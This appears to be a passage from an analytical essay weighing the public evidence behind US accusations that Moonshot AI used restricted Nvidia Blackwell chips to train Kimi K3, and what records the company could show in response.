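*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold 256 chips, about a tenth of the number that Unemployment Labs estimates for K3. K3's trace also doesn't match the B300. So even if the documents are genuine, they are weak evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

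Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that, according to CNBC's sources, Moonshot was looking for Blackwell capacity in Europe, in groups of 8,000 chips or more. Two of the sources said Moonshot mainly wanted to serve its users, and none said it had closed a deal. The Information had earlier reported that K3 was trained in the data centres of two Chinese firms. The reports are consistent in saying that Moonshot wanted Blackwell chips, but they name different places, so none of them confirms the claim about Thailand.

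Moonshot's silence about the chips should count for little. The company presumably knows what it used, since it named the H800, a Hopper chip, as the hardware for K2 and K2.5. But it had no known duty to keep records for the US government or share them. It also has a reason to stay silent even if it obeyed American law. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026), Chinese policy also blocks imports of Blackwells, so disclosing all its chips might get the company in trouble with the Chinese government.

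The same rule applies to the accuser. The US government says it has information, but it has no duty to publish this information and may need to protect its sources. It could still have published a commitment to its evidence in July. Then, if it later released the file, anyone could check whether it had adjusted the accusation to fit the trace found in November.

Moonshot could answer each claim with different evidence.

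| Claim | Public support | What Moonshot could show |
|---|---|---|
| It acquired GB300 servers | The government's word | Purchase records and an independent count of all its chips |
| It used GB300s in Thailand | The government's word | The rental contract and the cloud company's own logs, or an account of where it did its training |
| It probably trained models on them | For K3, the trace in the starting weights | Training records that an auditor re-runs, with evidence that ties them to other chips |
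| It distilled Fable for K3 | The government's word; Bessent's general remark about watermarks | Early commitments to the training data, and logs of its use of other companies' models |

A rental contract from Thailand would confirm part of the accusation, but it could also show a lawful reason for the trace. Training records would be most useful if Moonshot had published commitments to them before July.

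The penalty is also uncertain. Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist, while Kratsios named no consequence. According to Infobae, one of CNBC's sources said Moonshot's talks about renting chips continued after the accusation. Another said Moonshot would have had to pay 30 to 50 per cent more up front than a non-Chinese customer. Operators and their lenders wanted protection in case a later ban ended such deals. The prospect of a new law had apparently already made the chips more expensive for Moonshot, although nobody had proved a violation.

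The public evidence makes it very likely that Blackwell chips created K3's starting weights and fairly likely that they also trained the model. Nobody outside the US government can check whether Moonshot bought servers or used chips in Thailand. An export office could reasonably refuse licences for further shipments based on the public evidence, since it can reverse a mistaken refusal. Sanctions for an illegal purchase would need evidence of the purchase.
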